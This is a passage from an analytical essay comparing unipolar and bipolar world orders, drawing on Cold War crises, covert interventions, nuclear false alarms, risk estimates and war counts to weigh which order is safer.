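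The Soviet threat had more effect in 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and both superpowers flew in arms for their own side, which helped prolong the war. Moscow pressed Egypt to accept a ceasefire, and the Security Council called for one on 22 October, but Israeli troops then encircled Egypt's Third Army. Two days later Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed that the superpowers jointly send troops to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. That night American officials raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. They also pressed Israel to let supplies through to the Egyptian troops, and Israel agreed.

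Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's discussions, wrote in 1995 that the leaders had not intended to send troops and that the alert surprised them. If so, a bluff helped save the Egyptian army. Both superpowers eventually restrained their allies, but they had armed them first, and restraining them took a nuclear alert.

### Inside a superpower's own sphere

During the same weeks as Suez, a revolt in Hungary brought to power a government that tried to leave the Soviet alliance. On 26 October Eisenhower asked his advisers whether Soviet leaders might risk a world war to keep Eastern Europe. Dulles then said publicly that the United States did not regard Eastern European countries as potential military allies. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest on 4 November. Fear of a general war had restrained the United States, which might otherwise have helped Hungary, but it did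 not restrain the Soviet Union.

Rivalry may even have made things worse for the Hungarians. On 30 October the Soviet leaders agreed not to use force, but they reversed the decision the next day. According to an official's notes, Nikita Khrushchev argued that the Americans, British and French would take a withdrawal as weakness and go on the offensive. Without a rival, the Soviet Union would not have had this reason to keep Hungary, though it would still have had others.

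In August 1968 Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, whose communist government had relaxed censorship but was not trying to leave the Warsaw Pact. US President Lyndon Johnson called off a planned summit meeting and did little else. By contrast, after Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, Western governments gave it money and later arms, and Stalin never invaded. Yugoslavia also had its own army and no Soviet troops on its soil, so Western help was not its only protection.

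The Soviet Union gave governments in the Americas little protection from the United States. Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, bought weapons from Czechoslovakia in 1954, which gave the Americans another argument for an attack they were already preparing. The CIA armed a small force of exiles. At the Security Council, the Soviet delegate vetoed a proposal to pass Guatemala's complaint to a regional body in which Washington had most of the influence, but Arbenz still resigned in June after his officers deserted him.

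Soviet protests also made little difference in the Dominican Republic. In April 1965 rebels there tried to restore an elected president whom the army had overthrown, and Johnson sent troops because he feared a second Cuba. Cuba was the exception in the region. After the missile crisis of 1962 the United States promised not to invade it, though American covert operations there continued for years.

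### Intervening out of sight

When the United States tried to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War, it usually acted covertly and without sending troops. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, counts 64 covert attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989. The covert attempts included assassination plots, coups, secret payments to political parties and arms for rebels.

| Aim of the attempt | Covert | Open | Open cases |
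|---|---|---|---|
| To overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance | 23 | 2 | North Korea 1950, Libya 1986 |
| To stop a country from joining the rival or becoming a threat | 25 | 1 | Lebanon 1958 |
| To keep control of the Americas | 18 | 3 | Dominican Republic 1965, Grenada 1983, Panama 1989 |

The covert column adds up to 66, probably because O'Rourke lists two operations that the United States called off before they began.

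O'Rourke finds that outside the Americas, American planners preferred secrecy mainly because it made Soviet retaliation less likely. In the Americas, where they had less to fear from retaliation, they worried more about their reputation, since installing a brutal leader or overthrowing an elected one looked bad. The Soviet Union therefore influenced how the United States intervened, but it may have made the United States intervene more often rather than less, since many of the covert operations were meant to weaken the Soviet Union or keep other countries out of its camp.

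Secrecy also made intervention seem low-risk enough to try when success was unlikely. Eisenhower went ahead with the operation in Guatemala after hearing that it had about a 20 percent chance of success. Only 25 of the 64 covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power, and about half of those governments later fell to a coup, war, revolution or assassination. Four of the six open attempts followed a failed covert one.

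In more than 70 percent of the cases, someone at the time publicly accused the United States of interfering, so Soviet leaders must often have known or guessed. Secrecy may still have lowered the danger by letting both governments avoid acknowledging the interference, as they did with the Soviet pilots over Korea.

In Rovner, Grauer and colleagues' *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), reviewer Ryan Grauer admires O'Rourke's data but doubts that the attempts were as carefully reasoned as O'Rourke believes. A government that weighed the pros and cons well should have given up a method that usually failed. If Grauer is right, the secrecy may owe less to fear of Soviet retaliation and more to habit or wishful thinking.

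Researchers have no comparable list for the years since 1991, because many of the documents are still secret, but the open cases can be roughly compared. Outside the Americas, O'Rourke counts three open American interventions in the 43 years from 1947 to 1989. There were also three in the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, about twice the earlier rate. The first two were invasions followed by long occupations. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are what one would expect if the Soviet Union had led the United States to keep some of its interventions secret.

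### Iraq and Serbia without a protector

Monteiro argues that having only one great power made the American-led war against Iraq possible. As evidence, he quotes Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who complained after the war, "We don't have a patron anymore." Iraq had been a Soviet partner for almost two decades when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Aziz thought none of it would have happened if the Soviets had still been its patron.

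Soviet behaviour during the crisis supports Aziz. The day after the invasion, Moscow joined Washington in calling on all countries to stop supplying Iraq with arms, according to MERIP's *Continuity and Change in Soviet Policy* (1990). Later that month the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, citing officials, that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had decided that good relations with the United States mattered more than fading influence in the Middle East. A Soviet record from the National Security Archive shows that an Iraqi envoy was warned that "everything may end badly" if Iraq did not cooperate.

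The Soviet Union could have vetoed the resolution authorising force against Iraq. Instead it bargained over the deadline, asking for 30 January 1991 when the Americans wanted 15 January, according to Military Times' *Master Negotiator* (2021). The resolution set it at 15 January. In February Gorbachev proposed that Iraq leave Kuwait completely in return for a promise that nobody would attack its departing troops, according to Time's *My Final Visit with Saddam Hussein*. The ground war still began on 24 February. History News Network's *Hussein Wanted Soviets to Head Off U.S. in 1991* reports that Saddam told his aides Gorbachev was a "scoundrel" who had tricked him.

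Losing its Soviet patron may also have helped lead Iraq to invade Kuwait. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) uses Iraqi records to argue that Saddam knew the Soviet Union would no longer protect him. In February 1990 he told other Arab leaders that the United States would dominate until Japan and Europe restored a balance, within about five years. He expected Israel to attack in the meantime with American approval. By the summer he believed that Kuwait was part of the plot, because its overproduction of oil was hurting the Iraqi economy.

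A simpler explanation is that Iraq had about $80 billion of war debts and a rich, weak neighbour. Chardell does not deny the debts but thinks Saddam saw them as part of the threat. If Chardell is right, Saddam was in the position Monteiro calls extreme self-help, and his fear of a single superpower led him to attack a third country. A Soviet patron might have prevented the war at an earlier stage than Aziz meant, by stopping Iraq from invading Kuwait.

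When NATO attacked Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, Serbia's leaders played for time, hoping that Russia, still a powerful friend, would press NATO to stop. Instead, on 6 May, Russia agreed with the Group of Seven, the leading industrial democracies, on a plan to send peacekeepers to Kosovo, and by mid-May it was pressing Serbia to accept. Russia could not prevent the bombing but could improve the terms a little, since the plan also guaranteed Yugoslavia's borders.

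The Soviet Union did not protect Iraq in 1991, and Iraq had no protector in 2003 either. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush stopped well short of Baghdad. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later wrote that going further would have broken up their coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country. President George W. Bush took that risk in 2003, so something other than a protector must explain why the two presidents chose differently.

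### What holds back a sole superpower

Countries too weak to fight a sole superpower can still obstruct it. Robert Pape argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) that the war in Iraq had alarmed governments that used to be comfortable with American power. They could refuse the United States the use of their territory, delay it through diplomatic procedure, build trading blocs that excluded it, and show one another that they were ready to cooperate against it. Pape thought this could grow into military balancing if the United States kept starting preventive wars.

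Turkey is one of the best examples. The United States wanted to send troops through Turkey to open a northern front in Iraq. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell three votes short of the required majority. The American division meant for the north had to sail round to Kuwait, and the invasion began on 20 March without it.

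Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that governments obstruct the United States for ordinary reasons, such as trade, elections, concerns about their own region or disagreement with a particular policy. Most Turks opposed the Iraq war, and Turkey feared that it would encourage Kurdish separatists. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was fighting a close election in 2002 when he came out against the war. If these governments would have objected even if the United States had been weaker, they were not balancing against its power. Layne lists Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander among the other sceptics of soft balancing.

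Brooks and Wohlforth are probably right about the motives, but a refusal can hinder a superpower whatever the reason. A more serious objection, when judging safety, is that the refusals changed the invasion's route but did not stop it.

International approval may matter more through its effect on domestic politics. In 1990, Secretary of State James Baker sought United Nations support for the Gulf War partly to persuade Congress, according to Military Times. Even with that support, the Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47.

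A nuclear arsenal is a better defence. The United States attacked Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025 and 2026, and none of them had nuclear weapons. It has not attacked North Korea, although it also held back before North Korea had any. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a clearer case. President Biden sent Ukraine weapons but ruled out sending troops to fight, saying that would mean a third world war. Truman had given much the same reason for not attacking China. By most accounts Russia was no longer a superpower, so a country doesn't have to be one to restrain the United States in this way. The restraint also protected the invader rather than the country under attack, as it had in Hungary.

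Losses in earlier wars can also restrain a superpower. Monteiro expects these losses to build up until voters turn against further intervention. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and the United States withdrew from Somalia within six months. Twenty years later, after long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, President Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria for using chemical weapons. He did not have the votes and instead accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons. This restraint comes late because a superpower usually has to fight an unpopular war before its voters object to the next one.

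A rival can weaken this restraint. During the Cold War, a politician who opposed an intervention risked looking soft on communism. The Senate authorised force in South-East Asia in August 1964 by 88 votes to 2, a much wider margin than in the 1991 vote. But fear of terrorism can have a similar effect. In October 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate authorised the invasion of Iraq by 77 votes to 23.

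### When a rival restrains and when it provokes

Rivalry makes intervention more dangerous but also more tempting. In the earlier example, a superpower expected 20 units of harm from leaving a hostile small state alone and 12 from attacking it. Attacking would avoid 8 units of harm, but a war with the small state's patron would add 1,000. The superpower therefore holds back only if the risk of that larger war is above 0.8 percent, as it was in the example, where the risk was 2 percent.

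If the small state could join the rival's camp, and this doubled the harm from leaving it alone to 40, attacking would save 28 units. The risk of a larger war would then have to be above 2.8 percent to deter an attack, so the same 2 percent risk would no longer be enough. A rival restrains a superpower only where it adds more to the danger of intervening than to the reasons for intervening.

In North Vietnam, the United States faced a high risk of war with China, which had already fought in Korea to keep the Americans away from its border. The risk was much lower in South Vietnam, and fear of a communist victory gave the United States a reason to fight in a country it might otherwise have ignored. Hungary mattered a great deal to Soviet leaders, who had little reason to think the Americans would fight for it. Guatemala and the Dominican Republic mattered in the same way to American leaders,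 who had little reason to think the Soviets would fight for them. A small country next to a superpower may even be worse off when there is a second superpower, because its neighbour is more afraid of losing it.

Countries outside both spheres have more to gain from a second superpower. Egypt benefited in 1956 and 1973 because both superpowers cared about the Middle East and neither controlled it. A Soviet Union as strong as it had been in 1973 might have helped Iraq in a similar way in 2003, though that is a guess. Soviet support might also have given the Americans another reason to want Saddam gone.

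A patron can make its protection more believable by stationing its own forces in the weaker country, since an attacker would then have to kill them. But the other superpower may take great risks to keep those forces out, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962.

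## The risk of nuclear war between two superpowers

When one superpower held the other back, it was usually because a clash between them could have led to nuclear war. No such war happened, but that may be because deterrence made it very unlikely or because the two countries ran a serious risk for 45 years and were lucky. Since one nuclear war could do more harm than many small wars, whether one superpower or two is safer depends heavily on which explanation is right.

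### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when the Soviet Union tried to protect a client state. Exiles armed by the CIA had landed in Cuba in April 1961 and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. In July 1962 Khrushchev secretly agreed with Castro to put nuclear missiles on the island to deter another invasion, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

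All the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba and then invade. President Kennedy chose instead to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He announced this on 22 October and called it a "quarantine", because a blockade implies a state of war. He also said that the United States would treat any missile fired from Cuba as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the launch sites went on. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and long-range missiles, went to the last level of alert before war.

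On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he also asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow, killing its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy's advisers had expected the United States to bomb any anti-aircraft site that shot down an American plane, but Kennedy held off.

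The Joint Chiefs' plan was more dangerous than they knew, because Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invading army. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that a Soviet general revealed this at a conference in Havana in 1992. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during the crisis, had to hold on to a table to steady himself. The last Soviet warheads left Cuba on 1 December 1962, according to the National Security Archive (2013), 11 days after Kennedy lifted the quarantine.

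### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. It came up that night because its batteries had run down. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and bursts of cannon fire.

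According to accounts by other submariners, published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky thought war had started. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

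The details are uncertain. None of the men who later described the order saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public account, in 1997, he mentioned the nuclear torpedo only to complain about a newspaper headline. He said a captain in that position could have dived, assumed he was at war and acted accordingly, but he did not admit that Savitsky nearly did. The commanders also left the incident out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962.

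If the other accounts are right, a blocked stairway helped prevent a nuclear attack on American warships. Such an attack might not have led to a general war, but Kennedy would have had very little time to decide how to respond.

### The terms that ended the crisis

On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, reproduced by the National Security Archive, Robert Kennedy warned that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviet Union would retaliate somewhere in Europe and millions would die. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the United States could remove its Jupiter missiles there within four or five months, provided that Moscow kept quiet about it.

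Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would remove the missiles from Cuba. The United States then persuaded the countries hosting its Jupiter missiles to accept their removal. Italy had agreed, with mixed feelings, by late January 1963, according to the Wilson Center. The Jupiters in Turkey were gone by the end of April.

American officials denied for a quarter of a century that Kennedy had made a trade with Khrushchev over Cuba. In 1989 Kennedy's former speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted that he had cut the trade from Robert Kennedy's diary before publication. Until then, the public had reason to believe that Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm. Leaders who believed this might have pushed too hard in a later crisis.

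Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out and were willing to make concessions to get it, which is the best evidence that the peace was secure. But while they bargained, their own forces did things they had not ordered and, in the case of the Soviet submarine B-59, did not know about. People who attended the same meetings disagreed about the danger. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as one in a hundred.

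### False alarms

A nuclear war could also have started without a quarrel, if one side had believed a false warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow got onto the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

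The radars showed no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions were low, so officers doubted the warning from the start. Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

Five weeks earlier, Colonel William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, had received a false report at four in the morning that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) reports that he told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. By one account, Odom also once called Brzezinski to report 2,200 incoming missiles, and Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter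 when Odom called again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

The alarm of 3 June came from a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent other command centres the number of missiles detected, normally zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig reconstructed what followed for the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD judged the information false within 15 minutes, but nine minutes later an officer at the Pentagon called in more senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault came back three days later, and the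 crews started their engines again.

Podvig does not think human checks on the machines were enough. The officers could see from satellite and radar data that no attack was under way, but they kept following procedures built on the assumption that one might come at any minute.

The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile, then several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar confirmed these. He reported a false alarm. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Podvig as saying that "nobody would've pressed the button" even if Petrov had passed the warning on. Several higher command centres would have had to assess it, and Podvig says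 the Soviet leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

None of these alarms seems to have come close to causing a war by itself. Scott Sagan, who studied the American ones, worries more about an alarm during a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. Suppose a serious false alarm happens at random twice a decade, and the superpowers are in a grave crisis 1 percent of the time. Over 45 years there would be nine alarms and about a 9 percent chance that at least one came during a crisis. The real chance is probably higher, because forces on alert are busier and more likely to set off warnings. NORAD and other commands had false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, though few people knew of them for many years.

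### The argument over Able Archer

In early November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that they did neither.

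East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, and a spy at NATO headquarters told them that no war was coming. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic affairs. Some Soviet forces did go on alert, but that alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Miles also thinks the General Staff's quick acceptance of Petrov's judgement shows that it did not expect an attack.

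American documents, however, suggest that the war scare was real. The National Security Archive has published a 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was an air force intelligence chief in Europe during the 1983 exercise. It cites intercepted communications showing that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990, after more than 75 interviews, that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The State Department printed the memorandum in an official history in February 2021 and later removed it. A month after the memorandum first appeared, Miles (2021) still argued in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* that the scare was a myth.

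Miles and Perroots may both be largely right, because they describe different people. Miles has good evidence that the Politburo was calm, while Perroots wrote about air force units in Central Europe. Perroots feared what would have happened if the Americans had answered the Soviet alert with one of their own. The Americans did not, partly because he advised against it. The Soviet leaders might have stayed calm even then, but they would have been judging a real American alert instead of an exercise.

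### What 45 years without a war can prove

The superpowers avoided nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence that the risk was low than it seems. If the risk of war is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding war for 45 years is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵.

| Risk each year | Chance of war within 45 years | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 36% | 64% |
| 2% | 60% | 40% |
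| 3% | 75% | 25% |
| 6.4% | 95% | 5% |

Statisticians usually reject an assumption only if it would make what happened less than 5 percent likely. By that rule, 45 years without war rule out only yearly risks above about 6.4 percent. A yearly risk of 3 percent remains possible, even though it would have made war about three times as likely as peace over the whole period.

The Cold War's 45 years without nuclear war are still some evidence that the yearly risk was low. Suppose someone began the Cold War thinking that this risk was equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 45 years was 96 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. After those 45 years, the probability that the true figure is 3 percent falls from 50 percent to 25/(25 + 96), or about 21 percent.

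However, fewer historians would be around to study this record if there had been a nuclear war. Imagine 100 worlds where the risk of nuclear war is 3 percent a year. After 45 years, about 25 have avoided war. Suppose each of those has ten historians, while each of the other 75 has one among its survivors. Then 250 of the 325 historians, or 77 percent, look back on 45 years without nuclear war, as nearly all historians in safe worlds do. Someone who gave the 3 percent figure a 50 percent chance of being right, and who reasons as if they could have been any of these historians, should lower that chance only to about 44 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason, but it is a good reason not to treat survival as strong evidence that the risk was low.

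The calculation also wrongly assumes that every year carried the same risk. If Kennedy's lower figure of one in three was right, a few days in October 1962 carried nearly as much risk as 45 years at 1 percent a year. The Cold War as a whole would then have been very dangerous even if the other 44 years had carried almost no risk.

### Whether the danger fell after 1962

Those who think the peace was secure can argue that the two governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other about accidents, and in 1976 they signed a protocol on urgent messages, which seems to have stayed secret until 2013. From 1972 they limited some of their weapons. After 1962 neither tried anything as bold as secretly putting missiles on an island next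 to the other.

On this view, the near misses are evidence of safety because something kept each one from leading to nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised, officers doubted the warnings on their screens, and Perroots left American aircraft where they were. When a system has several safeguards, small failures can be common even though disasters are very rare.

Multiple safeguards can make a false alarm much less likely to lead to war, as long as they work independently. Suppose a false alarm leads to war only if three separate checks all fail, and each fails one time in ten. The chance of war is one in a thousand for each alarm. In a crisis, though, the same fear may affect the officer at the screen, the general and the president. If the checks tend to fail together, the chance may be closer to one in ten. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened in fairly calm times, so they didn't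 test how the checks would work in a crisis.

Arms control also reduced the danger less than the number of treaties suggests. The superpowers together had far more warheads in the mid-1980s than in 1962, and the missiles of the 1980s gave leaders less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Dangerous moments still occurred, including the nuclear alert of 1973 and the tensions of 1983. The risk probably fell after the Cuban missile crisis, but it did not fall steadily.

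### Under a sole superpower

The Soviet Union's collapse removed the main reason for a nuclear war, but Russia inherited the arsenal and still has more than 4,000 warheads for its armed forces. Russia has far fewer client states to defend than the Soviet Union had, so fewer local wars can bring it into conflict with the United States.

False alarms continued after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin thought he was under attack.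 Relations between Russia and the United States were fairly good in 1995, which made it easier for the Russians to wait, and this is an advantage of having no superpower rival.

Having only one superpower may also weaken deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could escape retaliation, was ending. Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union had in its last days, 58 percent fewer land-based long-range missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines. The submarines seldom left port, and Russia's warning system had large gaps. American missiles had become more accurate. Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach the United States.

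They did not recommend such an attack. They warned that Russia and China might keep their weapons on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely in a crisis. This resembles Monteiro's argument about small states, except that here the frightened states already have nuclear weapons.

Critics, including Podvig, replied that no president would trust a model that had to be right about every missile, since even a few that survived could destroy several cities. Russia has since deployed more mobile missiles, new submarines and new warning satellites, so the argument that an American first strike could succeed is weaker now than in 2006. It still shows that a large American lead can also reduce nuclear safety.

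After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden said that the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. The 35 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union dissolved rule out only yearly risks above about 8 percent, which is even weaker evidence than the Cold War's record. The belief that the danger fell therefore has to rest on the reasons for expecting fewer crises.

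### Estimates of the yearly risk

Since the risk cannot be calculated from the record, some researchers divide the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6 percent a year. He assumed that one in three such events would grow into a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to all-out war. Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and the estimate covers only wars that begin with a crisis of this kind.

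In *How Likely Is a Nuclear Exchange Between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez averaged estimates from historical frequencies, expert surveys and forecasts. The result was about a 0.38 percent chance per year of nuclear war between the two countries, or 16 percent over 45 years. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad method, but the experts and forecasters had all seen the same ambiguous history, so their estimates could share the same errors.

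*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports a survey of specialists and of forecasters with good records on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist estimated 4.5 percent and the median forecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.2 and 0.05 percent a year. These estimates cover wars between any countries, including India and Pakistan. The forecasters built their records on questions that resolve within a few years and often enough to be scored, so their accuracy may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

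All three estimates describe the risk in a world that had only one superpower or was arguably moving away from having only one, and none compares it with the risk in a world with two. A difference of only 0.1 percentage points a year would matter as much as the average of 300,000 deaths a year in the earlier hypothetical example, but neither forecasters nor historians can detect a difference that small.

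## Wars and deaths under each order since 1945

Researchers can count the wars fought since 1945, but they can't measure how close the superpowers came to nuclear war. They still disagree about which order was more warlike. Monteiro looks at how often great powers went to war, and the years after the Cold War look bad by that standard. Those years looked very good until about 2013 by Wohlforth's main measure, the number of people who died.

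### Monteiro's count

Monteiro used the Correlates of War project's list, which includes a war between states only if at least 1,000 people died in battle. He compared the wars with the number of "great-power years", counting one for each great power in each year, so two superpowers over 44 years make 88.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
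| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The 22 years after 1989 account for less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. Monteiro finds this especially puzzling because the United States is a democracy, and many scholars think democracies settle disputes more easily and fight shorter wars.

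These figures measure how warlike the average great power was, not how much war there was in the world. If two superpowers each start one war in 20 years, there are two wars, but the rate per great-power year is the same as for a sole superpower that starts one. Dividing by calendar years instead gives 6.8 percent a year under two superpowers (three wars in 44 years) and still 18.2 percent under one (four in 22 years). The rate under one superpower is then about 2.7 times the rate under two, instead of 5.3 times. The change is greatest for the period before 1945, when there were about six great powers at a time. That period had 33 wars in 130 years, or 25 percent a year, which makes it the worst of the three instead of nearly the best.

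The two superpowers spent a combined 14 years at war, so one or both were at war in at most 32 percent of the 44 calendar years, compared with 59 percent under one dominant power.

Counting by great-power years is better for judging whether a superpower behaves worse without a rival, while counting by calendar years is better for judging which world is safer to live in. A sole superpower would start as many wars as two rivals combined if it were about twice as ready as each of them to attack weak states. Monteiro's figures suggest it was more than five times as ready, but they are based on only seven wars.

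### The two wars in Afghanistan

The choice of wars matters even more than the choice of years. Monteiro's four American wars are Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003 to 2010. His three from the Cold War appear to be Korea, Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam, since American or Soviet forces fought in them during exactly 14 calendar years.

That leaves out the Soviet war in Afghanistan, from December 1979 to February 1989. It doesn't count as a war between states because Soviet troops were helping an Afghan government fight rebels. But American troops were doing the same within months of the 2001 invasion, and Monteiro counts every year of their war up to 2011. Wohlforth objects that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq quickly turned into civil wars, and that these long civil wars account for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since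 1990.

Monteiro's result depends on treating the two wars in Afghanistan differently.

| Wars included | Years with a superpower at war, 1946–1989 | Years with a superpower at war, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Monteiro's list | 14 of 44 (32%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Monteiro's list and the Soviet war in Afghanistan | 25 of 44 (57%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Only the fighting between states | 14 of 44 (32%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |

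The two periods are almost equal if both wars in Afghanistan count in full, but the period with two superpowers looks worse if neither army's fight against rebels counts.

The difference in the rate of new wars holds up better. Adding the Soviet war gives four in 44 years, or 9.1 percent a year, still half the later rate. But with so few wars, the difference could easily be due to chance. If Monteiro's seven wars had begun at random times over the 66 years, at least four would have fallen in the last 22 years about 17 percent of the time. The gap also narrows if the Cold War is taken to end in December 1991, after the war over Kuwait. Monteiro's count then becomes four wars in 46 years (8.7 percent a year) and three in the next 20 (15 percent a year).

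Much of the later record also stems from the attacks of September 2001, which al-Qaeda organised from Afghanistan. Eleven of the 13 years in which Monteiro counts the United States as being at war came after them. Wohlforth finds it hard to connect Monteiro's theory, in which small states without a patron arm themselves against the superpower, to what the Taliban and al-Qaeda did. The lack of a rival may still have mattered, because the United States could hardly have invaded a country on the border of a hostile Soviet Union.

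### Smaller interventions

A threshold of 1,000 battle deaths leaves out most uses of force, including the American invasions of Grenada and Panama. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, by Kushi and Toft (2023), lists many more American interventions, covering 1776 to 2019. Responsible Statecraft (2022) puts the total at 392, including threats, displays of force and covert operations. Half of them took place between 1950 and 2019, and more than a quarter after the Cold War.

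These shares imply that the United States intervened at least 98 times in the 29 years after 1990, or roughly 3.4 times a year, and at most 98 times in the 41 years before that, or roughly 2.4 times a year. It therefore intervened at least 40 percent more often once it had no rival.

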